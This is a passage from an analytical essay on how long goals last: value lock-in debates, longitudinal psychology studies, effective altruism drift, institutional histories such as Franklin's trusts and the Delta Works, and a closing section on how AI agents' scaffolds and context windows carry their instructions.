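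The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AGI could let those in power lock in their values indefinitely, because software can be copied exactly and need never die. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), Hanson replied that immortality is not enough for stable values, nor for taking over the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can all outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. He thought the only scenario in MacAskill's book that came close to producing lock-in was one in which a single AI system rapidly outgrew everyone else, and he doubted that this would happen. (MacAskill has since written, in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, that he isn't confident that events of this kind will occur, but thinks them likely enough to be worth preparing for.)

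Hanson's examples are weaker against Finnveden and colleagues than against a claim about immortality alone, because firms and nations can't return their staff to an earlier state or question an exact copy of a founder. His doubts about a takeover still apply, because an institution without dominance has to survive among rivals, and rivalry can change the world without anyone wanting it to. As Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, pointed out in a forum post, nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery should become common. He argues that no generation really chooses the future while competition is strong or values drift at random. He also thinks the changes in values that came with farming largely followed from changes in technology and economic life, so guarding a society's values would not have been enough to prevent the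 change.

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Assadi that Garfinkel supervised, uses the spread of farming to explain how competition can decide the future. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this kind of outcome, which are a world government, strong coordination among many states, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If competition would win without any of them, the chance of an unchosen future is at least the chance that none of them arises. That minimum is 12.5% if each has a 50% chance of failing to appear once the earlier ones have failed. For it to be below 1%, each of those chances would have to be about 21% or lower.

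Finnveden and colleagues have a partial reply that applies even in a world with rivals. They expect an AI system's values to constrain its behaviour much less than a person's do. An AI manager that cares only about woodland could run a sawmill as ruthlessly as one that cares only about money, if the profits would buy more woodland later. Competition would then favour the money-driven manager less.

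The reply works only as long as the trust keeps putting off the planting. Suppose the trust and a timber company start with equal assets and both earn 5% a year. The company reinvests everything and grows by 5%, while the trust spends a fifth of its income on planting and grows by 4%. After a century the company is 2.6 times as large as the trust, and after three centuries it is nearly 18 times as large. The trust could keep up by planting nothing, but then it would act just like the timber company for three centuries, even if it still intended to plant. It doesn't have to keep up if the law protects its land, so rules that limit competition may matter more to such an institution than how good its software is.

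A dominant institution would avoid the race, but Hanson warns that it could decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that large software systems become harder to change as their parts grow more dependent on one another, until people discard them and write new ones. Legal systems seem to become more tangled in a similar way, and empires have risen and fallen. Other firms can replace one that decays, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it. He calls this a neglected risk and leaves open which kinds of global governance would suffer from it.

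Software deteriorates mostly because people keep changing it to suit new uses and new machines. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could stop all change, which would largely avoid this problem. Such an institution might still be able to preserve a religious rite or enforce a ban on certain weapons. But an institution meant to cure diseases would have to keep learning, and its safeguards would have to work while it did.

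## How long individual people keep their goals

Sceptics about long-range goals listed many ways people lose them but did not say how often each happens. Psychologists have some relevant figures from studies that asked the same people the same questions over decades. Most measured personality traits, such as conscientiousness, and only a few asked about goals.

### Berkeley students at eighteen and at forty

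In 1992, 508 first-year students at the University of California, Berkeley, rated about two dozen life goals on a scale from 1 (not important to me) to 5 (very important to me). The goals included having children, becoming a community leader and writing good fiction. The researchers repeated the questions during college and again between 2013 and 2016, when 251 of the students replied, at an average age of almost 41. Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues grouped the goals into seven domains and measured how far people's answers had changed (*Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals*, 2020).

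One of their measures is rank-order stability, the correlation between a group's scores at two different times. It is 1 if the scores keep the same order and spacing, and 0 if the early scores don't help predict the later ones. Corrected for measurement error, the average across the seven domains was 0.55 from age 22 to 40 and 0.49 from age 18 to 40.

| Domain | Correlation, age 22 to 40 | Share of people whose rating fell, age 18 to 40 |
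|---|---|---|
| Family and relationships | 0.68 | 97% |
| Religious | 0.65 | 63% |
| Aesthetic | 0.62 | 98% |
| Political | 0.50 | 96% |
| Economic | 0.49 | 90% |
| Social (helping others) | 0.49 | 77% |
| Hedonistic | 0.44 | 100% |

Atherton and colleagues call this a remarkable degree of consistency, and I agree that it is for a gap of eighteen years, but a correlation of 0.55 still allows a great deal of individual change. If the scores follow bell curves, only about 35% of people in the top tenth for a goal at 22 are still in the top tenth at 40, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The top tenth matters most here because people who will spend thirty years on a goal probably start out caring about it more than most of their peers do.

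A correlation also misses any change that everyone shares. In an example from *Personality Development*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, three children score 20, 40 and 60 for agreeableness and, as young adults, 40, 60 and 80. The correlation is a perfect 1, although each score rose by 20 points. Likewise, if three friends rated a goal at 5, 4 and 3 in college and at 3, 2 and 1 in middle age, they would all value it less, but the correlation would still be 1.

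Something similar happened at Berkeley, on a smaller scale. The average importance of every domain fell, by between 0.08 standard deviations (social goals) and 0.40 (political goals). The shares in the table come from a statistical model of each person's trajectory. The share for hedonistic goals is 100% partly because, in the model, people barely differed in how fast those goals declined. People whose interest in one domain fell fastest tended to lose interest in others too, so people generally didn't replace the goals they lost.

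People may rate a goal lower because they have achieved it, rather than because they gave up. Someone who wanted children at 18 and has three at 40 may no longer think of having children as a goal. Atherton and colleagues also distinguish the importance of a goal from the effort people put into it. A person can rate ten goals as very important but has limited time to pursue them, so someone who drops eight may work harder on the remaining two. The students had also become much more conscientious, by almost a full standard deviation, so many were probably better at carrying out the goals they still had.

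The domains are also broad. The botanist could abandon her plant survey to study moths, and the would-be novelist could start a different novel every year, without changing an answer on a questionnaire like this. People presumably keep their general aims longer than the particular projects that serve them.

### Early changes that reversed

The students' goals changed fastest in college. The average correlation over those four years was 0.63. Had their goals continued to change at that rate, the correlation over the next eighteen years would have been about 0.12 instead of 0.55. (Not all students are so changeable or so steady: Atherton and colleagues cite another study of young adults in which the correlations for life goals were between 0.40 and 0.64 after only two years.)

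Some of the changes during college also seem to have reversed later. If people's goals at 18 affected their goals at 40 only through their goals at 22, the correlation between 18 and 40 would be roughly the product of the other two correlations, 0.63 × 0.55, or 0.35. It was actually 0.49, and it was higher than the product in all seven domains. Most likely, part of what people care about is fixed early, and they tend to return to it after a few years of wanting something else.

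The constant-hazard model assumes that a lost goal never returns, so it would count a student who lost interest in politics at 20 and ran for the city council at 38 as a failure. A hazard rate based on first lapses would therefore overstate how often people lose their goals for good.

### Personality over fifty years

In the Berkeley study, personality traits were only slightly more stable than goals, with an average correlation of 0.62 from age 22 to 40. Much larger studies of traits can therefore help show whether people become steadier as they age, which the Berkeley data cannot show.

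*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 longitudinal studies to estimate the correlation between people's personality trait scores 6.7 years apart. The correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and levelled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. This suggests that personality keeps getting more stable into middle age, but *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which combined studies published since 2005 and covered 178,503 people, found little evidence that stability increases after 25. If goals follow the pattern in the later study, a fifty-year-old's goals are no more likely to last another decade than a thirty-year-old's.

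The longest study to collect people's own descriptions of themselves at both ages began in 1960 with American high-school students. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers 1,795 of them gave at about 16 with their answers fifty years later. The average correlation was 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Assuming a bell curve, as before, about 60% of the people in the top half for a trait at 16 would still be there at 66, compared with 50% by chance.

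Damian and colleagues also found that between 20% and 60% of people, depending on the trait, had changed by more than measurement error could easily explain. For emotional stability, 42% had risen, 3% had fallen and 55% had stayed the same, according to Damian's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The test is conservative, so people who changed a little are counted as having stayed the same. It detects few changes over short periods. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, between 74% and 96% of students showed no reliable change in each trait over about five years.

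*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) followed 174 Scots over an even longer period. According to Damian and colleagues, the study found no statistically significant stability in any of the six characteristics it measured. But teachers supplied the ratings at 14, while the participants and people close to them supplied those at 77. A teacher and a husband may rate the same woman differently even if she hasn't changed, so the result is only weak evidence that none of these characteristics lasts for 63 years.

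Evidence about values, which are broader than goals, is thinner. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) used eight panel studies from four countries, with 166,971 participants, to estimate how the average person changes between 15 and 90. Of the 32 characteristics studied, the importance of religion changed least. Its rises and falls added up to 0.97 standard deviations over the 75 years, compared with 1.91 for conscientiousness. An average can stay level while equal numbers of people find and lose their faith, but the Berkeley students' religious goals were also among the most stable for individuals. Religious goals may last partly because congregations and festivals keep reminding people of them.

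### Expecting to stay the same

People who make thirty-year plans have to guess how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued in *The End of History Illusion* that people of all ages underestimate it. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences, and asked them how much they had changed in the past decade, how much they expected to change in the next, or both. According to Live Science's *You May Not Recognize Yourself in 10 Years*, the researchers compared the forecasts of people at each age with the recollections of people ten years older, such as 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted.

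Most participants came from the website of a French television show, so they were not a random sample. A more serious problem is that the comparison depends on memory. Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion* that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, accurate forecasts of change will look too low.

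The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another objection, which Berreby reported in Big Think. Suppose your favourite food, band, hobby, holiday and friend each have a 30% chance of changing within ten years. Your best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, but the chance that at least one will change is 83%. Someone who predicts no change in each one, but expects at least one to change, is therefore reasoning correctly. Ellenberg thought only the personality study avoided this problem, because it compared past and expected change on the same terms.

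Wright and colleagues found some independent support for the basic idea. They asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. People rated personality traits as changing less than almost everything else on the list, but in the panel data traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction did. These were beliefs about people in general, and people may be more or less realistic about themselves. If people do underestimate how much they will change, they will also underestimate how much they need diaries, deadlines and friends who ask about their progress.

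### Trials of precommitment

Economists have tested whether people will restrict their own later options, and whether doing so helps. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, describes an experiment with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen current and former clients an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. About 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone who received the offer, including those who declined it, than in the control group.

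Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried a harsher contract on Filipino smokers in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% of smokers offered the contract signed up, but smokers who were offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who were not. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, the contract produced about 27 extra passes for every hundred people who signed. The effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months, six months after the contract ended.

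Precommitment can work well for people who want it, but most people in both trials turned it down. The trials also lasted only a year, so they don't show whether precommitment would work for a goal held for thirty years. The smoking result suggests that a short contract can be enough if the temptation fades after the hardest period. But the novelist's temptation is just as strong in the tenth year as in the first, so he would have to keep signing new contracts.

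### People who left effective altruism

Members of the effective altruism movement try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many pledge a share of their income for life. Some have tried to find out how many keep the pledge, because a student who expects to lose interest should do good now rather than spend ten years preparing to do more.

*Empirical data on value drift*, a post by someone who had been in the effective altruism movement for about five years, covers people its author met in the first of those years. It includes only those who had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had done something about it, and had stayed in touch. The author sorted them by how much they contributed into a 50% group and a 10% group. Seven of the sixteen people in the 50% group had left it by the end. In reply to a question, the author estimated that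 about three-quarters of those who moved had only dropped to the 10% group, which leaves about two who quit altogether.

The constant-hazard formula turns these counts into yearly rates. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because there were only sixteen people.

| What counts as losing the goal | Lost in five years | Yearly hazard | Chance of keeping it for 30 years |
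|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the 50% group | 7 of 16 | 11.5% (4.4% to 24%) | 3% (under 0.1% to 27%) |
| Leaving the movement | about 2 of 16 | 2.7% (0.3% to 9.7%) | 45% (5% to 91%) |

The range in the second row is so wide that it rules out very little. Even so, the ranges in the table are too narrow, because they treat the sixteen people, who were all one person's acquaintances, as a random sample. The author left out anyone who lost interest within six months, and people who quit are probably harder to stay in touch with, so both rates may be too low for new members in general. The thirty-year figures also assume that the rates stay constant over time. The author recalled that changes came slightly more often in the early years, and if the rates do fall with time, more people would last thirty years than the table suggests.

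The difference between the rows matters more than either number, because the same sixteen people have a 3% or a 45% chance of keeping their goal for thirty years, depending on whether doing much less for it counts as losing it. *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, a later review that included several unpublished estimates, used a definition closer to the second row's. It counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and working on paths the community commonly considers high-impact. Its author came away with lower estimates of how many highly engaged people drop out. Commitment may make people less likely to leave, or those who become highly engaged may already be the sort of people who stay.

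Membership in a movement is an imperfect guide to a person's goals. Someone can stop going to meetings and still give away a tenth of her salary until she retires, while someone else stays because his job and most of his friends are in the movement.

### Drift or a change of mind

The later review deliberately leaves "value drift" undefined and counts departures instead. Most of this research has the same gap. A Berkeley graduate who cared about politics at 18 and doesn't at 40 may have learnt that she can do more good as a doctor, or she may have become busy and stopped noticing the news. Her rating falls in both cases, so any hazard rate based on such ratings combines endorsed revision with goal drift.

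If a woman who was committed to politics at 18 were asked at 40 whether she had good reason to give it up, her answer would reflect the values she holds at 40. Researchers would therefore also have to ask her at 18 to write down what would count as a good reason to give up politics and what would count as merely losing interest. At 40 she could describe what had happened, and someone else could compare her account with what she wrote at 18.

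## How long institutions keep their purposes

Unlike most people, institutions usually write down what they set out to do. A historian could compare the woodland trust's deed with its latest accounts and see how far its work had moved from its founders' aim. Researchers have seldom done this for large numbers of institutions. They have mostly counted how many still exist, which doesn't show whether they have kept their purposes. All Souls College in Oxford dates from 1438, and its founders wanted its scholars to pray for the dead, including soldiers killed in the wars with France. The college still exists, but its masses for the dead ended at the Reformation, and its fellows now do research.

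### National constitutions

A written constitution is meant to hold a country to certain principles for generations. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) identified 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006 in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. They counted a constitution as ended when a country formally suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. By that test, countries had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

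Constitutions lasted 17 years on average, and half had ended by year 18. Elkins and colleagues' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19. A constant yearly risk that ended half of them by year 18 would be about 3.9%, and would leave 15% in force at year 50. Elkins and colleagues give the actual share as 19% in one passage and 25% in another, so older constitutions seem to be somewhat safer, although the risk peaks at around year 10 and again at around year 35. Place matters more than age, with constitutions lasting 32 years on average in Western Europe and about ten in Africa.

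This definition of death depends on the procedure used, not on how much the text changes. South Korea has rewritten its whole constitution through amendments, which don't count as deaths, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Usually, though, replacing a constitution changes it more than amending it does. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, compared with 0.98 between the versions before and after a year of amendments.

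Even so, a constitution can outlive its purpose. General Pinochet commissioned Chile's 1980 constitution to make his authoritarian rule permanent, and Chile kept it, with large amendments, after becoming a democracy. The Dominican Republic, by contrast, adopted 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards, but for most of that time the way its rulers governed hardly changed.

The strongest predictor of a long life was how easily a country could amend the text. In the statistical model, a constitution that was easier to amend than most had a 70% chance of reaching fifty, and one that was harder to amend had a 13% chance. Elkins and colleagues explain this by what leaders do when a constitution stands in their way. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia amended the limits on their terms of office. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela lacked the votes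 to amend theirs, so they replaced the whole document. If a term limit exists to stop presidents from staying on, it failed in all five countries, but only two of the constitutions died. A flexible text lasts partly because it gives way. (The same caution applies to the safety commitments of AI companies, which the companies can usually rewrite themselves.)

### Listed companies

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers 26,561 firms that were listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 and reported at least some sales. It measures a firm's life from when the firm first reported sales in the database to when it stopped.

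Many of the listed firms that Daepp and colleagues studied were still reporting sales in 2009, so their full lifespans were unknown. Among firms that had already stopped, half had done so within about seven years, but that figure is too low because it omits the longest-lived firms. Methods that include the survivors' ages so far gave estimates between 10.5 and 12 years. Daepp and colleagues settled on a half-life of about ten years and found that a firm's chance of stopping in a given year hardly depended on its age. At that rate, a listed firm has a one in eight chance of still reporting sales after thirty years.

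Several of the studies mentioned earlier found that firms become safer as they get older. Part of the difference may come from when each study starts counting a firm's age. A firm that lists its shares has usually survived its riskiest years already, and has just raised money.

Few of these deaths were failures. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of them, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%. If bankruptcy and liquidation were the only causes of death and remained as common as they are now, the yearly hazard would be about 0.55%, and 85% of firms would last thirty years. That survival rate is probably too high, since another 28% of deaths had the cause "other" and some firms sell themselves because they are about to fail. But it shows how much survival rates depend on what counts as a death. When a large company buys a maker of hearing aids, the small firm counts as dead in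 the data whether its staff go on making hearing aids for decades or the new owner closes the workshop and keeps the patents.

### How means replace ends

Lifespans also reveal nothing about the purposes of the organisations that survive. The evidence on those comes largely from case studies of goal displacement.

The sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic account in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing mainly on the German Social Democrats, a party that wanted to overturn the existing order and had once been illegal. To fight effectively, it needed an organisation. A large organisation needs full-time officials, because members with jobs can't run newspapers and election campaigns in their evenings. The officials become skilled and hard to replace, and because their livelihoods depend on the party, they have reason to avoid any confrontation that might lead the state to ban it. In 1914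 the party's deputies voted to fund Germany's part in the First World War, partly out of fear for the organisation, though many deputies and members also believed they were defending their country.

Robert Merton described another way institutions lose their purposes in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. An organisation needs its officials to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to care about the rules. Their attachment to a rule can then outlast the reason for it. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew for an American expedition to Antarctica. Officials refused him American citizenship because applicants had to live in the United States for five unbroken years, and he had spent part of that time at the expedition's base. The rule presumably existed to test an applicant's attachment to the country, and officials could defeat that purpose by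 applying it, without being selfish or lazy.

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick showed how allies can change an organisation's aims. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, supply cheap electricity, control floods and improve the land in a poor region. Private power companies and many local people distrusted the authority, so it ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges. The colleges had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an association dominated by better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions to avert a threat.

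The outsiders brought their own aims. The farm programme did little for tenants and poor black farmers, and the authority sided with the colleges against other federal agencies that were trying to help these farmers. The authority had also planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs for conservation and public use. The agricultural staff wanted that land to stay in private hands, and the authority cut back its purchases. The electricity programme, which the authority's leaders cared about most, went ahead. The authority had arguably given up part of its purpose to protect the rest, so whether its goals were displaced depends on which goal is considered the main one.

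The woodland trust could go wrong in all these ways. Its foresters might depend on timber sales for their wages, its wardens might inspect deer fences around woods that no longer need them, and a neighbouring landowner on its board might steer the trust away from his grouse moor. But researchers choose their case studies because displacement happened, so we can learn from them how it works but not how common it is.

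### A foundation that achieved its aim

An organisation can also lose its purpose by fulfilling it. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938. *Marching to a Different Mission*, by Baghdady and Maddock, quotes its mission as "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against the disease. The foundation became known for its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, and later took that name. In 1958 Time's *Medicine* column reported that it had raised $560 million in twenty years and spent $34 million of it on research, which produced Jonas Salk's vaccine, among other things. Much of the rest paid for patients' care.

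The vaccine was licensed on 12 April 1955, after a trial involving 1.8 million schoolchildren. The United States had nearly 58,000 cases of polio in 1952. By 1962, according to Time, there were fewer than 1,000 a year, and no case has originated in the country since 1979. Few charities have met a founding aim so completely. The foundation now had about 3,100 local chapters and a famous name, but much less work to do.

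The sociologist David Sills had studied the foundation's volunteers while this was happening. According to a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, his book *The Volunteers* (1957) ends by considering what becomes of an organisation that has fulfilled its function. Sills called the replacement of an achieved aim by a new one "succession of goals", and thought the foundation was more likely to adopt a new aim than to close. The book came out before the foundation announced its choice.

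On 22 July 1958 Basil O'Connor, president of the polio foundation now called March of Dimes, announced that it would work to prevent birth defects. March of Dimes's own history describes this as a careful choice that O'Connor had been preparing for five years with the help of opinion polls. Other evidence suggests that the foundation wanted to keep going and then looked for a new purpose. In an oral history interview at Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that O'Connor was talking about mental health as the next field on the day the polio vaccine was announced. Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, notes that donations had begun to fall in 1954, before the vaccine trial results, and that the foundation also expected to lose volunteers.

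The foundation's old methods did not suit its new purpose. A vaccine could nearly eliminate polio because polio is one disease with one kind of cause. Dron shows that "birth defects" was a label the foundation popularised for a wide variety of conditions, most of them chronic, with many causes. She remarks that the difficulty of eliminating them ensured the programme's long-term viability. The foundation later took up healthy pregnancy and then premature birth, which it added to its mission statement in 2005. Its 2003 campaign aimed to cut the rate of premature births by at least 15% by 2010, but the rate kept rising, and the foundation extended the campaign to 2020.

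By the definitions used here, the change of 1958 was probably an endorsed revision. The founding aim was nearly complete, the leaders chose the new one openly, and it continued an interest in childhood disability. But the decision to keep the foundation open does not seem to have depended on whether it could use the money better than any other charity. Someone who had given her dimes to end polio had largely seen that happen, and might reasonably have preferred the foundation to close.

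### Franklin's two hundred years

In a 1789 addition to his will, Benjamin Franklin tried to guide an institution for two centuries. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to grow over that time. Franklin had started his own printing business with loans from two friends, and he wanted each town to lend the money to married tradesmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship there. He set the loans at £15 to £60 and the interest at 5%. Borrowers had to repay a tenth of the loan each year and have two people vouch for them as security.

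£1,000 would grow to about £131,000 in a century if it was always out on loan and every borrower repaid. Each town would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century. After the second century, each fund would hold about £4,061,000, which Franklin divided between the town and its state. The table's dollar forecasts use the exchange rate of Franklin's day, and its results come from Walter Isaacson's 2003 biography of him.

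| | Franklin's forecast | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first century | £131,000 (about $580,000) | about $400,000 | about $172,000 |
| End of second century | £4,061,000 (about $18 million) | nearly $5 million | about $2.3 million |

Both of Franklin's funds survived, but both fell far short of what he expected. Over a century, even a slightly lower rate of return makes a large difference. At 4% instead of 5%, £1,000 grows to about £50,500, less than two-fifths of the sum Franklin expected.

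The loan scheme declined first. As factories replaced workshops, fewer young men served apprenticeships, and those who did often couldn't find two people to vouch for them. Boston's managers put most of the money with a life insurance company, where it earned interest but helped no tradesmen. Philadelphia kept lending but changed the purpose, and from 1940 its loans were mostly mortgages. Franklin had also made Boston's selectmen, the town's elected officers, managers of the fund along with three ministers. Boston no longer had selectmen after it became a city in 1822, and lawyers later disputed who had inherited their role.

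The public works changed as well. Franklin suggested that Philadelphia pipe in water from Wissahickon Creek, but the city built waterworks on another river long before the hundred years were up. Philadelphia's share went to the Franklin Institute, now a science museum. Boston used its share, with a matching gift from Andrew Carnegie, to found a technical school. When the trusts ended in the 1990s, the rest of Boston's money went to the same school after a legal struggle, and Philadelphia put its city share into scholarships.

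Whether Franklin got what he wanted depends on how broadly one defines his aim. His plan to lend to young craftsmen on his terms had failed by the late nineteenth century. His wider aim of helping young people learn a trade and set themselves up did better, since the Boston school has taught technical trades for more than a century. He would probably have been pleased with the school. In the same document, he admitted that he had perhaps flattered himself with "a vain fancy" that his arrangements would continue uninterrupted.

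### The Delta Works

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Within a month the government had appointed a commission to prevent another such flood. The commission planned to dam most of the region's estuaries, which would shorten the coastline by hundreds of kilometres, and to raise the dikes elsewhere. Two waterways would stay open so that ships could reach Rotterdam and Antwerp. Parliament made the plan law in the Delta Act of 1958, when the work was expected to cost 3.3 billion guilders over 25 years.

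The commission also chose a standard for the most populous part of the country, where the defences had to withstand a water level that the sea would exceed only once in 10,000 years on average. The mathematician David van Dantzig had given the commission a method for choosing such standards, which was to raise a dike until another centimetre would cost more than the expected damage it would prevent. Later engineers could repeat the calculation with new figures for the sea, the land and the people behind the dike.

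Work went roughly as planned until the last and largest dam, across the Eastern Scheldt. A solid dam would have turned a tidal estuary into a freshwater lake and destroyed its oyster and mussel beds. Fishermen and conservationists campaigned against it, and in the mid-1970s the government and parliament chose a barrier with 62 steel gates, which stay open in normal weather and close in storms. The barrier cost far more than a dam and opened in 1986, eight years after the dam was due. Near Rotterdam, the government dropped a plan to raise dikes through old town centres and built another movable barrier, finished in 1997. By then the works had cost about 8.2 billion guilders, partly because of inflation.

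So the government replaced two major parts of the design and added the health of the estuary to the aims, but kept the founding aim of protecting people from the sea. No surge since has caused a disaster like that of 1953. This is only limited evidence that the defences work, because even defences that failed once a century would have a 67% chance of getting through forty years. Engineers can get better evidence by inspecting the gates, measuring the dikes and comparing them with the standard. In 2017 the Netherlands changed its standards again, still with the aim of protecting people, and based the new ones on the chance that a flood will kill any given resident.

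### Five handovers

Every long-lived institution has to pass its purpose from one set of leaders to the next. Suppose that each handover has an 87% chance of preserving the founders' aim. Most boards would be content with those odds when appointing a director. But the chance that the aim survives five handovers is

0.87⁵ = 0.498,

or about even. If each director serves for six years, that takes thirty years. To have a 90% chance of surviving five handovers, the aim needs about a 98% chance at each.

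| Chance at each handover | After 5 handovers | After 11 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 50% | 22% | 6% |
| 95% | 77% | 57% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The Netherlands changed its prime minister eleven times between the flood and the completion of the barrier near Rotterdam. A Franklin trust whose managers each served ten years would have had about twenty handovers. With an 87% chance of surviving each handover, the Dutch aim would have been unlikely to last through all eleven, so its real odds were probably better, though one success can't show by how much. They may have been better because a new prime minister inherited an act of parliament, a permanent agency of engineers and several half-built dams, and no party wanted to argue against flood protection.

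The arithmetic depends on handovers being equally risky and independent of one another, and neither is likely. The first handover may be the most dangerous, because the institution loses whatever the founder knew but never wrote down. After that, each director may appoint like-minded people, which protects the original aim if the director holds it but makes it harder to recover if she doesn't. An institution can also return to a lost aim, for example if trustees reread the deed after twenty years of selling timber and start planting again.

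### Very old institutions

People often counter this by pointing to institutions that have lasted for centuries. Daepp and colleagues calculated that at a hazard of about 10% a year, a firm has a 0.0045% chance of surviving for 100 years. Out of a hundred million firms, about 4,500 would reach that age, and probably none would reach 200. Yet several firms, especially in Japan and Europe, are more than 200 years old.

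A small minority of safer firms would be enough to explain the very old ones. If one firm in a thousand had a yearly hazard of 1%, a hundred million firms would include 100,000 of these safer ones. About 13,500 of them would reach two hundred years, and four or five would reach a thousand. Very old firms are therefore good evidence that firms face different risks, but no evidence that an ordinary firm, or a new one that imitates the old ones, has much chance of lasting as long.

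Lists of survivors are especially misleading about causes, a problem known as survivorship bias. If nine in ten of the oldest firms are family businesses, family ownership seems to explain their survival. But if nine in ten of all the firms that existed at the time were also family businesses, ownership made no difference. Checking this requires records of the firms that died, and most of those are lost. Even the stock market database contains almost no deaths before the 1970s, so Daepp and colleagues repeated their analysis with data from 1975 onwards and got similar results. The Franklin trusts and the Delta Works are open to the same doubt, because both are famous partly for having lasted, and a bequest that a town council spent within a few years would attract little attention.

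The lists also record names and dates, not purposes. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that dated its founding to 578, was reputedly the oldest company in the world. It borrowed heavily to invest in property during the boom of the 1980s and went into liquidation in 2006, when the Takamatsu Corporation bought its assets. Under its new owner it went back to building temples. By the usual definition the company ended in 2006, but it may have followed its original purpose more closely after the sale than it had twenty years before.

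### Narrow and broad purposes

A narrow, measurable purpose is easier to defend. The Milwaukee playground administrators couldn't settle their argument because they had no measure of success, whereas a Dutch engineer could show that a dike was half a metre too low. A narrow purpose may also help attract supporters. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary of Baghdady and Maddock's article, when the polio foundation needed a new mission, it first chose a broad one and lost donations and volunteers, then recovered after narrowing the mission to birth defects. However, this is evidence about how the organisation survived, not how it kept its purpose, which had already changed.

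A narrow purpose can be completed, as the fight against polio in the United States was, or become pointless, as Franklin's loans did when apprenticeships declined. A broad purpose, such as the welfare of children, avoids both dangers, but it survives partly because almost anything counts as serving it. An institution with a broad purpose could change most of what it does without anyone being able to show that it had abandoned that purpose, so such purposes may only appear to last longer.

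Evidence from constitutions hints that specific rules can last if they are not too hard to amend. Elkins and colleagues expected detailed constitutions to die sooner, because they constrain leaders on more points, but found that longer ones lasted slightly longer. Constitutions that were hard to amend did seem to die sooner. The Dutch arrangement combined a specific standard with a procedure for revising it, and the standard's purpose was clear enough that the people revising it could tell whether they were still serving that purpose. Franklin's instructions were just as specific, but he gave his managers no way to adjust them except by going to court or quietly ignoring them, and they did both.

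## How long AI agents hold a goal in tests and in use

Language models keep no memory between calls, so an AI agent depends on its scaffold to show the model its instructions each time it chooses an action. Tests of how long agents hold a goal are therefore partly tests of their scaffolds. Most of these tests run for hours, or a few days at most, although some simulate a year or more.

### What carries the goal

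The instructions usually come at the start of the context window, the text a model can take in at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that researchers often confuse the size of the window with the length of the task or with the system's memory. A model can get through a long task with a small window if the scaffold keeps summarising what has happened, and even an enormous window provides no lasting memory if every session starts blank.

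The woodland trust might have an agent run its tree nursery, with instructions to raise native saplings for the valley and to sell the surplus only to pay for planting. Even while those instructions are in the context window, thousands of lines about orders and prices accumulate after them. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, so the agent may start to favour sales over planting. Once the window is full, the scaffold has to drop or summarise some of the text. If it drops the oldest text first, without protecting the instructions, the goal is lost at once. A summary might keep "sell surplus saplings" but omit the reason, and the agent would then treat selling as the goal. The agent can also keep lasting notes in a file outside the window, but they have no effect unless it opens the file.

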